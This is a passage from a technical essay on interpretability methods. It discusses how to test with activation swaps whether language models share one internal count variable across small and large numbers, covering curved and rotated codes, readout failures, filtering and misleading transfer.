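To settle the question, a researcher could train the same multi-object GRUs but learn one subspace from running counts of 1 to 10 and another from 11 to 20. Each range has 90 ordered pairs of different counts. If the researcher chose the pair first and then a sequence that contains each count, every pair would get about 111 of 10,000 training swaps. The gaps between paired counts would also match across the two ranges, because the ranges are equally wide.

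The subspaces should be small, and four dimensions are a sensible starting point given Grant's result, then one and two. The researcher would then test each subspace on both ranges and calculate its normalised recovery.

In small-range training, the total count should stay at ten or below after the swap. If a base with a swapped count of 8 then receives five more objects, it reaches 13, and the search will favour directions that also work for large counts. The large range can't be isolated in the same way, because a network that has to give 15 responses passes through the small counts as it counts down to zero. The same countdown affects the native large-range subspace, so comparing with that subspace should remove most of this effect.

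Small counts should come from long sequences as well as short ones, because otherwise the subspace might depend on how long the network had been running. For example, after 15 of 20 responses the count is 5, but the network has already processed more than thirty tokens.

It would be strong evidence for one variable if a subspace learned on small counts worked about as well on large counts as a subspace learned on large counts, and vice versa. Recovery near zero in both directions would favour separate mechanisms, although a curved or rotated number code could also produce it. Scores for individual counts would help show whether any decline is gradual or abrupt.

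Training another set of networks on more long sequences could show how much of the slope comes from practice. Their exposure to small and large counts would be closer to equal, though never fully equal, because every long sequence also passes through the small counts. If the slope flattened in these networks, unequal practice would be a likely cause of the original slope.

The researcher should also check whether swapped states resemble natural ones. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and three co-authors built an artificial layer with ten classes and divided eight of them into a closely spaced group and a widely spaced group. They learned an alignment on one group and tested it on the other. The further the swapped activations were from natural ones during training, the worse the alignment transferred, and this distance accounted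 for 73% of the variation in transfer scores. Transfer improved when they trained the alignment to bring each swapped activation close to the average natural activation with the same values. The rerun could include a version trained this way, because otherwise a poor alignment might be mistaken for a separate mechanism.

No published study appears to have learned a count subspace on one number range and tested it on another. Wu and colleagues used a similar design with two price brackets, but the variable they transferred was the answer to a yes-or-no comparison rather than a count. Feucht and colleagues used DAS on numbers, but drew their 4,096 pairs for each task at random instead of separating them by size.

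*Counting Circuits* separates the ranges, but it measures accuracy rather than the effect of swaps. Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on images with 1 to 10 objects raised its accuracy from 35% to 48% on images with 11 to 20 objects, and from 10% to 18% on images with 21 to 30. The model may have learned a shared count variable, but it could equally have learned to find the objects better, which would help even if it then counted small and large numbers of them in separate ways.

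## Failed transfer when one number variable is curved, rotated or compressed

The reuse test compares directions, but a network can have one count variable without using the same directions across its range. The variable might follow a curve, be rotated between small and large counts, or place large counts closer together. A subspace learned on small counts can then fail on large ones, and the low score alone looks like evidence of two mechanisms.

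### A count on a circle

Suppose a layer with two neurons places the counts on a circle of radius 1, with each count 15 degrees further around than the last. A count of n has the activation (cos 15n°, sin 15n°). The readout measures the angle, divides it by 15 and prints the nearest whole number. The network therefore uses one variable, the angle, and one readout for every count.

Going from 2 to 4 moves the activation from (0.87, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.87), a change of (−0.37, 0.37). Going from 8 to 10 moves it from (−0.50, 0.87) to (−0.87, 0.50), a change of (−0.37, −0.37), which is perpendicular to the first change.

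The best single direction for counts 1 to 5 is (−0.71, 0.71). Swapping along it gives the predicted answer for all 20 ordered pairs of different counts in that range. But the activations for 8 and 10 have the same coordinate along this direction, 0.97, so swapping that coordinate between them changes nothing. Swapping it between any other pair of counts from 7 to 11 also leaves the answer unchanged. IIA is therefore 1 on the small range and 0 on the large one, although swapping the whole plane gives the predicted answers in both ranges.

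One direction already gives a perfect score on small counts, so a search on those counts is not rewarded for finding the second direction, which accounts for only 2.4% of the variation among the activations for 1 to 5.

Comparing each range's subspace with a pooled subspace is also misleading when the variable lies on a circle. Each range needs one direction and the two together need two, so the estimate of shared directions is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The ranges do use separate directions, but they still share one variable. The odd-and-even check doesn't reveal the problem, because the odd counts, the even counts and all the counts together each need the same plane.

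A researcher can distinguish one curved variable from two separate mechanisms by learning subspaces on several windows of counts and testing each subspace on the other windows. The table compares the circle with the gated network described earlier, which here uses one direction for counts up to 5 and another for larger counts.

| Learned on | Tested on | IIA, one variable on a circle | IIA, two mechanisms |
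|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 1–5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1–5 | 3–7 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 1–5 | 7–11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1–5 | 13–17 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 7–11 | 9–13 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

On the circle, transfer depends only on the distance between the windows, whereas with two mechanisms it depends on whether the windows are on the same side of the boundary, so the last row separates the two cases. Transfer recovers at 13–17 because the curve has turned by 180 degrees and runs along the original line again. Few real curves will return so exactly, so a steady loss of transfer between neighbouring windows is a more dependable sign of a curve.

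### Curved counts in language models

Language models represent some counts along curves. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026; first published online by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters since the last line break, compare that count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits.

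A linear probe can predict a count accurately even when the activations represent that count along a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. Yet a linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985.

On the circle, a linear probe can fit the counts well even though swapping activations along its direction moves the count only part of the way. The probe has an R² of 0.99 on counts from 1 to 11, but swapping the activation for 2 into 4 gives 3 instead of 2, and swapping 10 into 8 gives 9 instead of 10.

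Gurnee and colleagues changed whether Claude broke a line by swapping activations in all six dimensions of the subspace. At the end of a line of 42 characters, they subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count, within that subspace, at three early layers and the last two tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. On a straight line, 150 distinguishable counts would need activations of very different lengths, while giving each count its own direction would take up too many dimensions. Shorter ranges should need less curvature, and the researchers found only moderate curvature near the end of the model for counts of 1 to 15 characters. So curvature may matter less in a test that stops at 20 than in one that goes to 150.

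*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a similar curve in the open model Llama-3.1-8B. It resembled a helix, and three dimensions captured 96.8% of the variation among the averages. Removing those dimensions at layer 5 made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had little effect.

They then trained the model to place its activations for counts up to 150 closer to an ideal helix, without training it on line breaks. Across line widths up to 300, the average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, and some of the largest gains came at long widths. This is some evidence that counts above and below 150 share a mechanism. But copying only the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so most of the gain must have come from changes outside the helix. So a curve that is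 easy to see on a plot may be only part of what controls the answer.

Swapping only part of a curve can also produce activations that the model never normally computes. On the circle, putting 1 into 3 along the single direction gives an activation of length 1.12, outside the circle. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that moving activations in a straight line pushed a model's predictions away from the intended distribution, while moving them along the curve kept the predictions closer to it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that for weekdays and months, distances along the curve matched differences in the model's output better than straight-line distances did.

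### A rotated copy in text and images

The rotated copy described earlier also fails the reuse test. The best evidence that models contain such copies comes from Juan and colleagues, who compared text with images rather than small numbers with large ones. They gave Gemma4-12B-it addition and subtraction problems with answers from 0 to 99, either as text or as an image of the same expression. For each of the four combinations of operation and format, they learned a 22-dimensional subspace at layer 43 of 48, at the last position before the answer.

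Reusing a subspace directly worked fairly well between addition and subtraction in the same format, with an average normalised recovery of 77.3%. The average was 53.2% between text and images with the same operation. Those recoveries ranged from 30%, when the text addition subspace was applied to image addition, to 69%, when the image subtraction subspace was applied to text subtraction.

Juan and colleagues then tested whether the two formats differed only in orientation and scale. They took the same pair of expressions in both formats and calculated the difference between the source's and the base's coordinates, Δ_text in one subspace and Δ_image in the other. Over many pairs, they found the rotation Q and the single scale factor α that came closest to satisfying

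Δ_image = α Q Δ_text

To change an answer in an image, they converted the difference measured in text and added it to the base activation:

h′ = h_base + R_image α Q Δ_text

They tested the converted swaps on expressions left out of the fitting, in both directions between text and images:

| Map between the subspaces | Average normalised recovery |
|---|---|
| None (direct reuse) | 53.2% |
| Rotation | 71.8% |
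| Rotation and scale | 91.4% |
| Any linear map | 96.3% |
| Scale without rotation | 0.6% |
| Random rotation, with or without scale | below 1% |

Scaling alone does much worse than direct reuse because it copies the first coordinate of one subspace into the first coordinate of the other, and the directions of two separately learned subspaces aren't in the same order. The fitted rotation therefore works partly by matching up the directions. Direct reuse avoids this problem because it reads from and writes to the same subspace.

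The scale factor was about 0.65 from text to images, so the same change in a number moves the activation less for images. When both the format and the operation changed, as from text addition to image subtraction, combining maps through an intermediate condition recovered 79.9% on average, compared with 80.7% for maps fitted directly. Such a close match would be unlikely if each map only fitted accidental features of its own data.

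### Directions that the output layer can't read

All four conditions end in the same ten digits, so the shared geometry could still have come from the output. To check this, Juan and colleagues split each subspace into 9 readout directions, which directly affect the choice of the next digit, and 13 hidden directions, which don't. There are nine readout directions because the differences between ten digit vectors span at most nine dimensions.

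Removing the digit readout from the swap reduced the swap's IIA from between 0.70 and 0.87 to below 0.01, while removing nine random dimensions instead left it between 0.34 and 0.79. But the remaining directions, which the output layer couldn't read, still carried the number. Juan and colleagues aligned these directions across conditions using 80 of the 100 possible answers, then tried to identify the other 20 from their position. The nearest match was correct 75.5% of the time, compared with 5% by chance and 38.3% for random directions that the output layer also couldn't read.

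The hidden directions mainly affect the digit after the next one. When two numbers shared a first digit, such as 52 and 57, swapping only the hidden directions left that digit unchanged but made the other number's second digit the model's top choice in 77.6% of cases. Juan and colleagues found the same division in Ministral-3-14B, although IIA there was only 0.30 to 0.40 even with a 32-dimensional subspace.

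Because of this division, a test across number ranges might appear to show a failure to transfer even if the model keeps all its numbers in one code. If all the small answers have one digit, training puts little pressure on R_small to include the hidden directions. Swapping activations in that subspace might then change only the first digit of a two-digit answer.

### Is a rotated copy one mechanism or two?

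If the network represented small and large counts as rotated copies of each other, whether it used one mechanism or two would depend on what later layers do with the copies. If separate sets of weights process the two copies and each set produces its own answer, damaging one set would leave the other working, and the two could fairly be called separate mechanisms with the same format. If a later component converts both copies into a common form, they share a mechanism from that point on.

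Gurnee and colleagues found an attention head in Claude, one of the units that move information between token positions, that does something like this. Claude stores the current character count and the line width on separate curves, whose directions have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 (1 would mean that they point the same way). The head multiplies each by a different set of weights. This raises the maximum similarity to almost 1, and each count aligns best with a slightly larger width. The head therefore responds strongly when the count is just below the width, which signals that the line is almost full.

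In that case, the rotation is part of the network, whereas Juan and colleagues fitted theirs from outside it. They showed that the two formats arrange numbers in the same way, but not that any part of the model converts one format into the other. For two number ranges, the equivalent evidence would be a later layer where activations can be reused directly across ranges, or weights that align the two copies. Without either, it would be more accurate to report one number code in two orientations than one variable.

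### When the fitted map creates the match

A flexible map can also make unrelated codes appear to match, and the risk is greater when there are few numbers to fit. In 22 dimensions, a rotation has 231 adjustable values and an unrestricted linear map has 484. Juan and colleagues could fit these values to thousands of pairs, but a range such as 1–4 has only four counts.

The average activations for four counts span at most three dimensions. An unrestricted linear map in three dimensions has nine adjustable values, enough to turn the three steps between the small counts into any other three steps. If the small counts span all three dimensions, the map can match 1, 2, 3, 4 with 5, 6, 7, 8 perfectly, but it can also match them perfectly with a shuffled order such as 7, 5, 8, 6. A rotation with one scale factor has only four adjustable values, and it can match the two sets perfectly only if the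 six distances between counts have the same proportions in both.

Even that restriction isn't always enough. If a network represented each count by a vector of the same length, at right angles to the others, the six distances would be equal, and a rotation could match the two ranges in any order. The researcher should repeat the fit with the numbers shuffled. If the shuffled fit does as well as the real one, the match is not evidence of a shared order of numbers.

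Hu and colleagues used this shuffling control when they compared the numbers 1 to 9 across tasks. Most pairs of tasks had less than 20% of their variation in common directions, but after rotation and scaling, the mismatch between them averaged 0.010, compared with about 8 to 27 times as much when the numbers were shuffled. In Juan and colleagues' test on left-out answers, shuffling reduced the success rate from 75.5% to 5.2%, close to chance. Their 91.4% success rate comes from a less strict test, because a new expression can have the same answer as one used in the fitting.

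A test across ranges should also hold out whole counts when fitting the map, and each range needs more than four counts. With four or fewer, the held-out count may lie along a direction that the fit never used. Ranges of eight or ten counts and a subspace of one or two dimensions would give the map much less freedom.

### Compressed scales

Compression can reduce transfer even when all the counts lie along one direction. On a logarithmic scale, a count of n is at position ln n, so the gap between 2 and 3 is 0.405, while the gap between 14 and 15 is 0.069, about one-sixth as wide.

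Suppose each swap adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the network prints the count whose position is nearest. A swap that should give 3 succeeds 99.8% of the time, but one that should give 14 succeeds 53% of the time. If the error comes from the network, it affects R_large as much as R_small, so normalised recovery should stay close to 1.

Recovery can fall, however, if the error comes from the learned direction. If R_small is tilted 10 degrees toward a direction that encodes the kind of item, each swap moves the count 97% of the way (cos² 10°) and adds 17% of the difference in kind (sin 10° × cos 10°). If that difference is typically 0.3, the added error is about 0.05. Small counts almost always come out right despite this error, so training on them does little to correct the tilt. Training on large counts would correct it, because about half the swaps would fail.

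As a result, R_large works on small counts, but R_small works poorly on large ones. The invented scores from earlier had this pattern, with a recovery of 0.90 in one direction and 0.50 in the other, so compression could also explain them. To test for compression, the researcher can measure the angle between the two subspaces, which should be small if compression is the cause, and look at the wrong answers. When the activation for 10 is swapped into a run with a count of 16, a compressed variable would tend to give errors such as 9 or 11, while a separate mechanism would leave the answer at 16. If the tilt is the problem, training R_small on more pairs with more varied items should also improve its transfer.

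### How compressed are number codes?

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, measured the spacing of written numbers in the activations of six models. They asked each model to repeat a number and projected the activations onto their first principal component. They averaged the positions of numbers near each successive power of ten and calculated an index of how fast the gaps between these averages grow. The index would be 10 on an evenly spaced number line and 1 on a logarithmic one.

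The index ranged from 0.54 in Pythia-2.8B to 1.33 in a small Llama 3.2 model, so the spacing was close to logarithmic or even more compressed. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the projection barely kept the numbers in order, which makes its index of 1.14 hard to interpret. Length may explain some of the compression. For random letter strings with about as many tokens as the numbers, the index in Pythia was 0.53, almost the same as for numbers.

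The index also depended on the choice of projection. It rose to between 1.15 and 14.87 when AlQuabeh and colleagues used a method that finds the direction most closely related to the known values. This method favours directions along which the numbers look evenly spaced, so it can hide compression. They also point out that a logarithmic curve looks nearly straight over a narrow range. Their first group contains all the numbers from 1 to 20, so the study doesn't show how the spacing changes within the ranges discussed here.

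In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) put 26 numbers, including every number from 1 to 10 and others up to 1,000, into simple sentences and measured the distances between their activations. At every layer in the second half of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, logarithmic spacing fitted these distances better than even spacing. At the best layers in Llama, the rank correlation with the measured distances was 0.93–0.96 for logarithmic spacing and 0.51–0.69 for even spacing.

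### Clear geometry with little effect

Cacioli also tested whether the models use this scale by asking them which of two quantities was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". He found the direction that best predicted the logarithm of a number, shifted activations along it, and compared the effect with that of shifts along ten random directions. In Llama, a shift along this direction at layer 5 changed the probability of the answer by 0.028 on average, 4.07 times as much as a random shift. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, the ratio was only 1.22.

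The contrast is interesting but not yet strong evidence. It is much smaller in Mistral, where the ratios were 2.85 at an early layer and 2.29 at the layer with the clearest pattern. The paper gives two values for the effect at Llama's layer 23, 0.001 in a table and 0.011 in the text, though both are well below 0.028. Cacioli also fitted a direction with 4,096 entries to only 26 numbers. Many directions would have predicted those numbers perfectly, so the one he tested may not be the one the model uses.

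Curvature might also explain the weak effect at layer 23. A shift along one straight direction can have very little effect if the model reads the number from several directions, as the circle shows. Or the model may have finished the comparison by that layer, in which case the scale is still well ordered but no longer affects the answer.

Straight directions can work in other settings. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) used regression to find subspaces for properties such as birth year. Changing activations within those subspaces altered three models' answers to questions such as whether one footballer was born before another. Cacioli's result is therefore one more reason to choose the layer by the effect of swapping activations there rather than by how clearly it orders the numbers.

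## Failed transfer when the model cannot report large counts

IIA depends on the number the model prints, so it can be low even when a swap changes the internal count correctly. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Qwen2.5-32B gave the right answer for every list of ten common words but for only 5% of lists of eleven, usually answering 12. Suppose a researcher swaps 11 into a run with 14 items, and the internal count becomes 11. The model will probably print 12, as it usually does for an ordinary list of eleven, and the swap will count as a failure.

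Normalised recovery corrects for this only if the model misreports large counts equally often whichever subspace the researcher swaps. If the model reports almost no large counts correctly, there is no native ceiling. The correction could also fail because training rewards R_large for making the model print 11 instead of 12, so R_large may pick up directions that offset the model's error but are unrelated to the count. Training on small counts does not reward R_small for including those directions, so R_small could score lower even if both ranges share one variable.

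### Counts that a probe can read but the model misreports

The list-counting study gave seven models the same lists of 3 to 15 items. On 520 lists of common words, their accuracy ranged from 30% to 89%. When a model was wrong, a linear probe on its last layer still recovered the true count in 85–96% of cases, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

The errors differed between models. Three of the four Qwen-based models and Gemma 2 27B often gave a nearby even number for an odd count, OLMo 2 32B favoured a few mid-sized numbers, and 99% of Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers were too low. The same internal count could therefore produce a different pattern of failed swaps in each model.

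However, the readout may not be the only obstacle to transfer. In the study, a probe trained on lists of 3 to 10 items predicted about 9.9 on average for every length from 11 to 15, and its predictions never rounded to the right number. Activations therefore hardly move along the small-count direction between 12 and 14, so swapping along it would do little even with a perfect readout. A probe trained on every length except one recovered the missing count more than 70% of the time for 11, 12, 13 and 14. Either a curved variable or a separate mechanism could explain these results.

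Venkatesh found a similar gap between probe results and model answers in lists that repeat one word. In Llama-3.2-1B, a probe tracked the number of repetitions almost perfectly from the first layer on, yet the model printed 8 for every length tested from 8 to 15. Swapping activations between two of those lengths would probably leave the answer at 8, whichever subspace the researcher used.

Venkatesh traces the 8 to a late MLP block, a part of a layer that processes each token position separately. He applied the model's output matrix to intermediate activations, a method called the logit lens. Just before this block, the top-scoring number was 12 for every length tested from 8 to 15, and just after it the top-scoring number was 8. Removing the block changed the answer to 16 for lists of 12 and 15 but never produced the right count, so the block helps explain which wrong number the model gives,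 but not why its answer is wrong.

The probes in both studies may also be detecting prompt length rather than a count, because longer lists make longer prompts. Venkatesh's probes used only 13 prompts of repeated words, one for each length, so count and prompt length were perfectly correlated.

In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra found evidence that late components harm large counts in particular. In two models with about 30 billion parameters, they could still decode the correct count when the answer was wrong. The average activations for neighbouring large counts were 3 to 6 times closer together than those for neighbouring small counts. Suppressing some late MLP blocks raised accuracy on large counts by up to 20% without reducing it on small ones. Crowding of the activations therefore can't explain all the errors, since part of the damage happens late in the network and is reversible.

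Models misreport small counts too. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answers ranged from 1 to 3, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected by chance. They found late components that lowered the score of the correct answer. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) studied images of one to nine objects and found that probes for the true count and for the printed count used different directions. Moving activations toward the true count's direction improved the answers, while random shifts made them worse. They needed the true count to choose the direction, so the result shows that the direction affects the answer, but not that the model already had the right count. A researcher should check for misreporting in both the small and large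 ranges.

### Can the output layer read the count?

A model's output matrix has one row for each token. Multiplying a row by the final activation gives that token's score, or logit, and the token with the highest logit is the model's most likely output. If the rows for the digits were perpendicular to the direction that encodes the count, moving the activation along that direction would not directly change which digit has the highest logit.

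*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) reports roughly this arrangement in Qwen3-8B. The prompts varied passage length and the number of distracting items independently of the count, which makes it less likely that the probes only read length. The cosine similarity between the count direction and the number rows averaged 0.016, about the same as the 0.013 for random directions.

Garcia then retrained only the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9, 36,864 weights in total. The model's accuracy rose from 13.7% to 60.7% when it had to choose among those nine digits, but it never gave the right answer when it could generate any token. A linear probe reached 98.7%. An adapter that changed the attention layers instead of those rows reached 83.1% in free generation. *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, by Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues, also reports digit directions perpendicular to the count.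 A small correction to the output matrix restored single-digit accuracy by up to 80% across six models.

The angle alone can't explain the errors, though, because Garcia found nearly the same cosine, 0.015, on more natural prompts that Qwen3-8B answered correctly 88.7% of the time. Later layers can convert a count into a form that lines up with the digit rows, so an earlier count direction doesn't need to. The repair trains nine rows on correct answers, which in effect makes them a new linear probe. Its success confirms that the final activation contains the count, but not that the original model used that count to produce its answer.

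### How high models can count

Before choosing a large range, the researcher needs to know where the model's counting breaks down. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* measured this for 205 models by asking how many copies of a letter appeared in a comma-separated sequence. A model's limit is the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. The median was 50 and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. These are some of the limits for models available by August 2026:

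| Model | Counting limit |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 518 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 317 |
| Grok 4.6 | 226 |
| Claude Opus 5, without reasoning | 179 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 96 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12 |

Swaps require access to activations, so outside researchers mostly work with open models like the last three. A test on counts up to 20 would exceed Qwen2.5 7B's limit and nearly reach Llama 3.1 8B's. Repeated measurements of one model can also differ by 20–30%, so the large range should end well below the limit.

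Accuracy drops abruptly at the limit, typically from above 80% to below 20% over a span about a tenth the size of the limit. A large range that crosses this point could produce a sudden drop in IIA that looks like a switch between mechanisms.

The written form of the answer doesn't seem to cause the collapse. When seven models wrote their answers as words, their limits were 0.80 to 1.28 times as high as with digits, with a median of 1.00.

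Swaps can also lose their effect beyond the model's counting limit. In the three open models whose answers followed shifts at the item positions, the answer changed by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item of shift below the limit, but by at most 0.1 beyond it. This looks like failed transfer because the same directions control small counts but not large ones. However, the printed answer can't show whether the subspace stopped encoding the count or the later layers stopped using it.

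The study also compressed the running count in sequences beyond the limit, so that the internal count at the last item fell just within the limit. Gemma 4 26B then printed the compressed count, so its readout still worked on a long list if the internal count was low enough. The other five open models did not recover.

### What filtering by correct answers costs

The simplest safeguard is to keep only base and source prompts that the model answers correctly without a swap. Datta and colleagues use a stricter rule, requiring the source run to favour the correct answer and to favour it clearly more than the base run does.

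The researcher should report how many pairs this filtering removes from each range. If the model's accuracy is 95% on small numbers and 40% on large ones, and prompts are paired at random, about 90% of the small pairs would remain but only 16% of the large ones. If there were 1,000 large pairs to start with, 160 would remain, and an IIA of 0.45 would have a margin of error of about ±0.08, compared with ±0.03 before filtering.

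Keeping only the prompts the model answers correctly can also change which numbers the test compares. In Qwen2.5-32B, this filter would keep nearly all lists of ten but almost none of eleven. The remaining large pairs would mostly consist of even numbers at least two apart, so an imprecise swap could look accurate. Rebalancing can't fix this if almost no prompts remain for a count.

A model may give the correct count only because that number is its default answer. Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 for lists of eight items, but it also answers 8 for longer lists. The researcher should check how often each number the model prints is correct, and exclude any number that it also gives for many other counts.

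The most serious problem with filtering is that it can remove evidence of a second mechanism. Suppose a network counts small lists exactly but estimates large ones, so it gets 14 right only a quarter of the time. The filter keeps the estimates that happen to be correct and discards the errors that would have revealed the estimation. Filtered results therefore apply only to large counts that the model reports correctly, and are best presented alongside the unfiltered results.

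### Scores that register partial success

A graded score can detect a change in the model's preferences that is too small to change the printed answer. Datta and colleagues use the logit difference, D, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the average logit of the two strongest wrong answers. For a swap, the correct answer is the one that the algorithm predicts. The share of the effect recovered is

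recovered share = (D_swapped − D_base) ÷ (D_source − D_base)

D is measured for the same predicted answer in the base run, in the source run and after the swap. Suppose the activation from a count of 12 is swapped into a run with a count of 14, and D for the answer 12 is −4 in the base run, 3 in the source run and −1 after the swap. The swap raises D by 3, and the two runs differ by 7, so the recovered share is 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. The model still doesn't print 12, so the swap counts as a failure under IIA. If R_large recovers 0.90 on the same pairs, R_small has nearly half the native effect.

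Checking only the printed answer can miss an intervention's effect. In Llama-3.2-3B, Venkatesh replaced a late MLP block's output with its average output on lists of different words. The logit difference moved toward the correct count at all six lengths tested, by 1.9 to 5.9, but the model printed the correct count at only three.

Logits are better than probabilities for detecting whether a swap has made a large number more likely. When a number is not among the model's top choices, its probability is close to zero and may barely change even if its logit rises substantially. If each digit is a separate token, the researcher can supply the first digit that the candidate numbers share and compare logits for the second. The list-counting study did this for lists of eleven items. Given the first "1", Qwen2.5-32B assigned a probability of 0.89 to 2 as the second digit and only 0.11 to the correct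 digit, 1.

A logit difference can also rise because a swap damages the activation. If putting 12 into 14 lowers only the logit of 14, D increases for 12, but also for 11 and 13. The researcher should therefore compute D for 11 and 13 as well, and repeat the swap in random subspaces of the same size. A real transfer should raise D more for 12 than for 11 or 13.

Distance from the predicted count is easier to interpret. If swapping the activation for 12 into a run on 14 gives 13, the swap has moved the answer halfway. But the average distance can mislead when errors follow a pattern. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Gemma 4 26B's most common error was an answer exactly ten too low, and 32 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors beyond its limit were exactly 100 too low. Such answers are far from the right number but have the same last digit, so the researcher should report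 the individual errors as well as their average size.

Another option is to compare the swapped run with the model's answers for ordinary lists of the source's length. Suppose activations from a list of eleven are put into a run on a list of fourteen. If Qwen2.5-32B then prints 12 about as often as it does for a real list of eleven, the swap has reproduced both the count and the model's usual error. As with any test based on the source's own answer, the swap must happen before the layers where the answer is already represented as a word.

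### Repairing or bypassing the readout

If the model can't report large counts at all, the researcher can read the count with a decoder instead. The decoder should be trained on ordinary runs from both ranges and then frozen, so that it can't adapt to the swaps. It must also be about equally accurate in both ranges. Garcia's repaired output rows would not meet this requirement, because they were right for 96% of passages with one or two items but only 30–51% of those with four to seven, while a probe stayed at 97–100%. Rows trained on natural prompts also didn't work on the synthetic ones, so the decoder needs training on the same kind of prompt as the test.

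The decoder's location matters as much as its accuracy. If it reads the activation that the researcher has just changed, it may only recover the copied value. The residual stream can still contain that value several layers later, even if no later computation has used it. A better test is to swap activations at the item positions and decode at the final position, because the count can only get there if the model moves it.

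Hasani and colleagues' CountScope reads the count another way, by copying an activation into a short counting prompt. It still relies on the model to report the count, so it helps mainly when something about the original prompt causes the error.

The table shows how a decoder could distinguish the explanations when 12 goes into 14:

| Printed after either swap | Decoded after R_small swap | Decoded after R_large swap | Likely explanation |
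|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12 | 12 | Shared directions, faulty readout |
| 14 | 14 | 12 | Different directions, faulty readout |
| 14 | 14 | 14 | The swap does not affect the count at the decoder |

When printed answers give no native ceiling, the researcher should train both subspaces to change the decoder's output. The result shows which directions control the decoder's output, which is a weaker finding than showing which directions control the model's answer.

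Changing the network itself is riskier because it can make correct answers wrong. The list-counting study reversed and halved the output of a late MLP block, which corrected 20–25% of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B. In Qwen2.5-32B, the change corrected 84 answers in total but spoiled 182. Any such repair needs checking on ordinary prompts from both ranges before the swap. Numbering the items before answering made three models almost perfectly accurate, but they could then copy the last number they had written, so a swap would no longer test the same way of counting.

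### Is a readout that fails on large counts a second mechanism?

If a model stores small and large counts in one variable but reports only the small ones correctly, it treats the two ranges differently. That difference should count as a second mechanism only if the model's answers for large counts vary with the count, even roughly. Llama-3.2-1B doesn't meet this standard, because it answers 8 whether the list has 8 items or 15.

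The size of the number may not be the cause either. Llama-3.2-3B miscounted ten repeated words but counted them correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated them. If a mechanism for large numbers caused the miscount, it should still be active when only the separators change.

Garcia's repaired rows show that a readout can suggest a boundary between small and large counts even when a probe can read both almost perfectly. The rows' accuracy fell sharply from counts of one or two to counts of four to seven, close to where people stop recognising quantities at a glance. Garcia attributes the drop to competition from other tokens. Before the repair, the correct digit ranked 9th among all tokens when the count was one, but 70th when it was seven. On this account, the drop reflects how strongly the model favours each digit, not a change in how it counts.

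The evidence could still support separate readouts. If one set of late components converted small counts into digits, another converted large ones, and the answers from both followed the count, then the two ranges would share one count variable up to a particular layer and have separate readouts after it.

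## Successful transfer without a shared variable

A subspace learned on small counts can work equally well on large ones even if the network counts the two ranges separately. Normalised recovery would then be close to 1, as it would be for a shared variable. This may happen because the swap is made too late in the network, after the counting is done, because it acts through directions that the network doesn't normally use for counting, or because the map used for the swap is flexible enough to fit almost anything.

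### Shared printing instead of shared counting

The simplest way to get a misleading success is to swap activations too near the output. If the network uses separate routes for short and long lists, those routes have to merge before it outputs a number. Swaps made after they merge transfer because both ranges share the same output process.

Testing transfer at several layers can show where separate representations of the two ranges take a common form. Suppose the native subspaces reach an IIA of about 0.8 in both ranges at every layer from 15 to 25, while normalised recovery is 0.1 at layer 15, 0.2 at layer 18 and 0.9 from layer 21 on. Someone who tested only layer 22 would report one variable. Results from all the layers suggest that the change happens around layer 20, either because separate routes merge there or because a later component aligns two rotated copies.

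The earlier task that adds a number K to the count can also distinguish the count from the printed answer. A subspace that passes this test in both ranges holds more than the printed answer. Juan and colleagues instead removed the directions that the output layer reads directly. This is a less complete safeguard because the remaining directions may still hold a later digit of the answer.

### Dormant directions

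A swap earlier in the network can still change the answer through a route that the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrated this with a pair of directions. Activations vary between inputs along the first direction, but nothing later in the network responds to it. Activations normally stay the same along the second, dormant direction, but changing them would alter the output. A swap along a line between the two directions picks up a difference from the first and writes part of it into the second.

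A counting network could produce the same illusion. Suppose it stores short counts in S and long counts in L, and prints S + L + D, where D is a dormant coordinate that is 0 on every input. It also stores P, which is twice the list length and has no effect on the answer. P is 28 for a list of fourteen and 24 for a list of twelve. Swapping 12 into 14 along the direction halfway between P and D splits the difference of −4 equally between the two coordinates, so D becomes −2 and the network prints 14 − 2 = 12.

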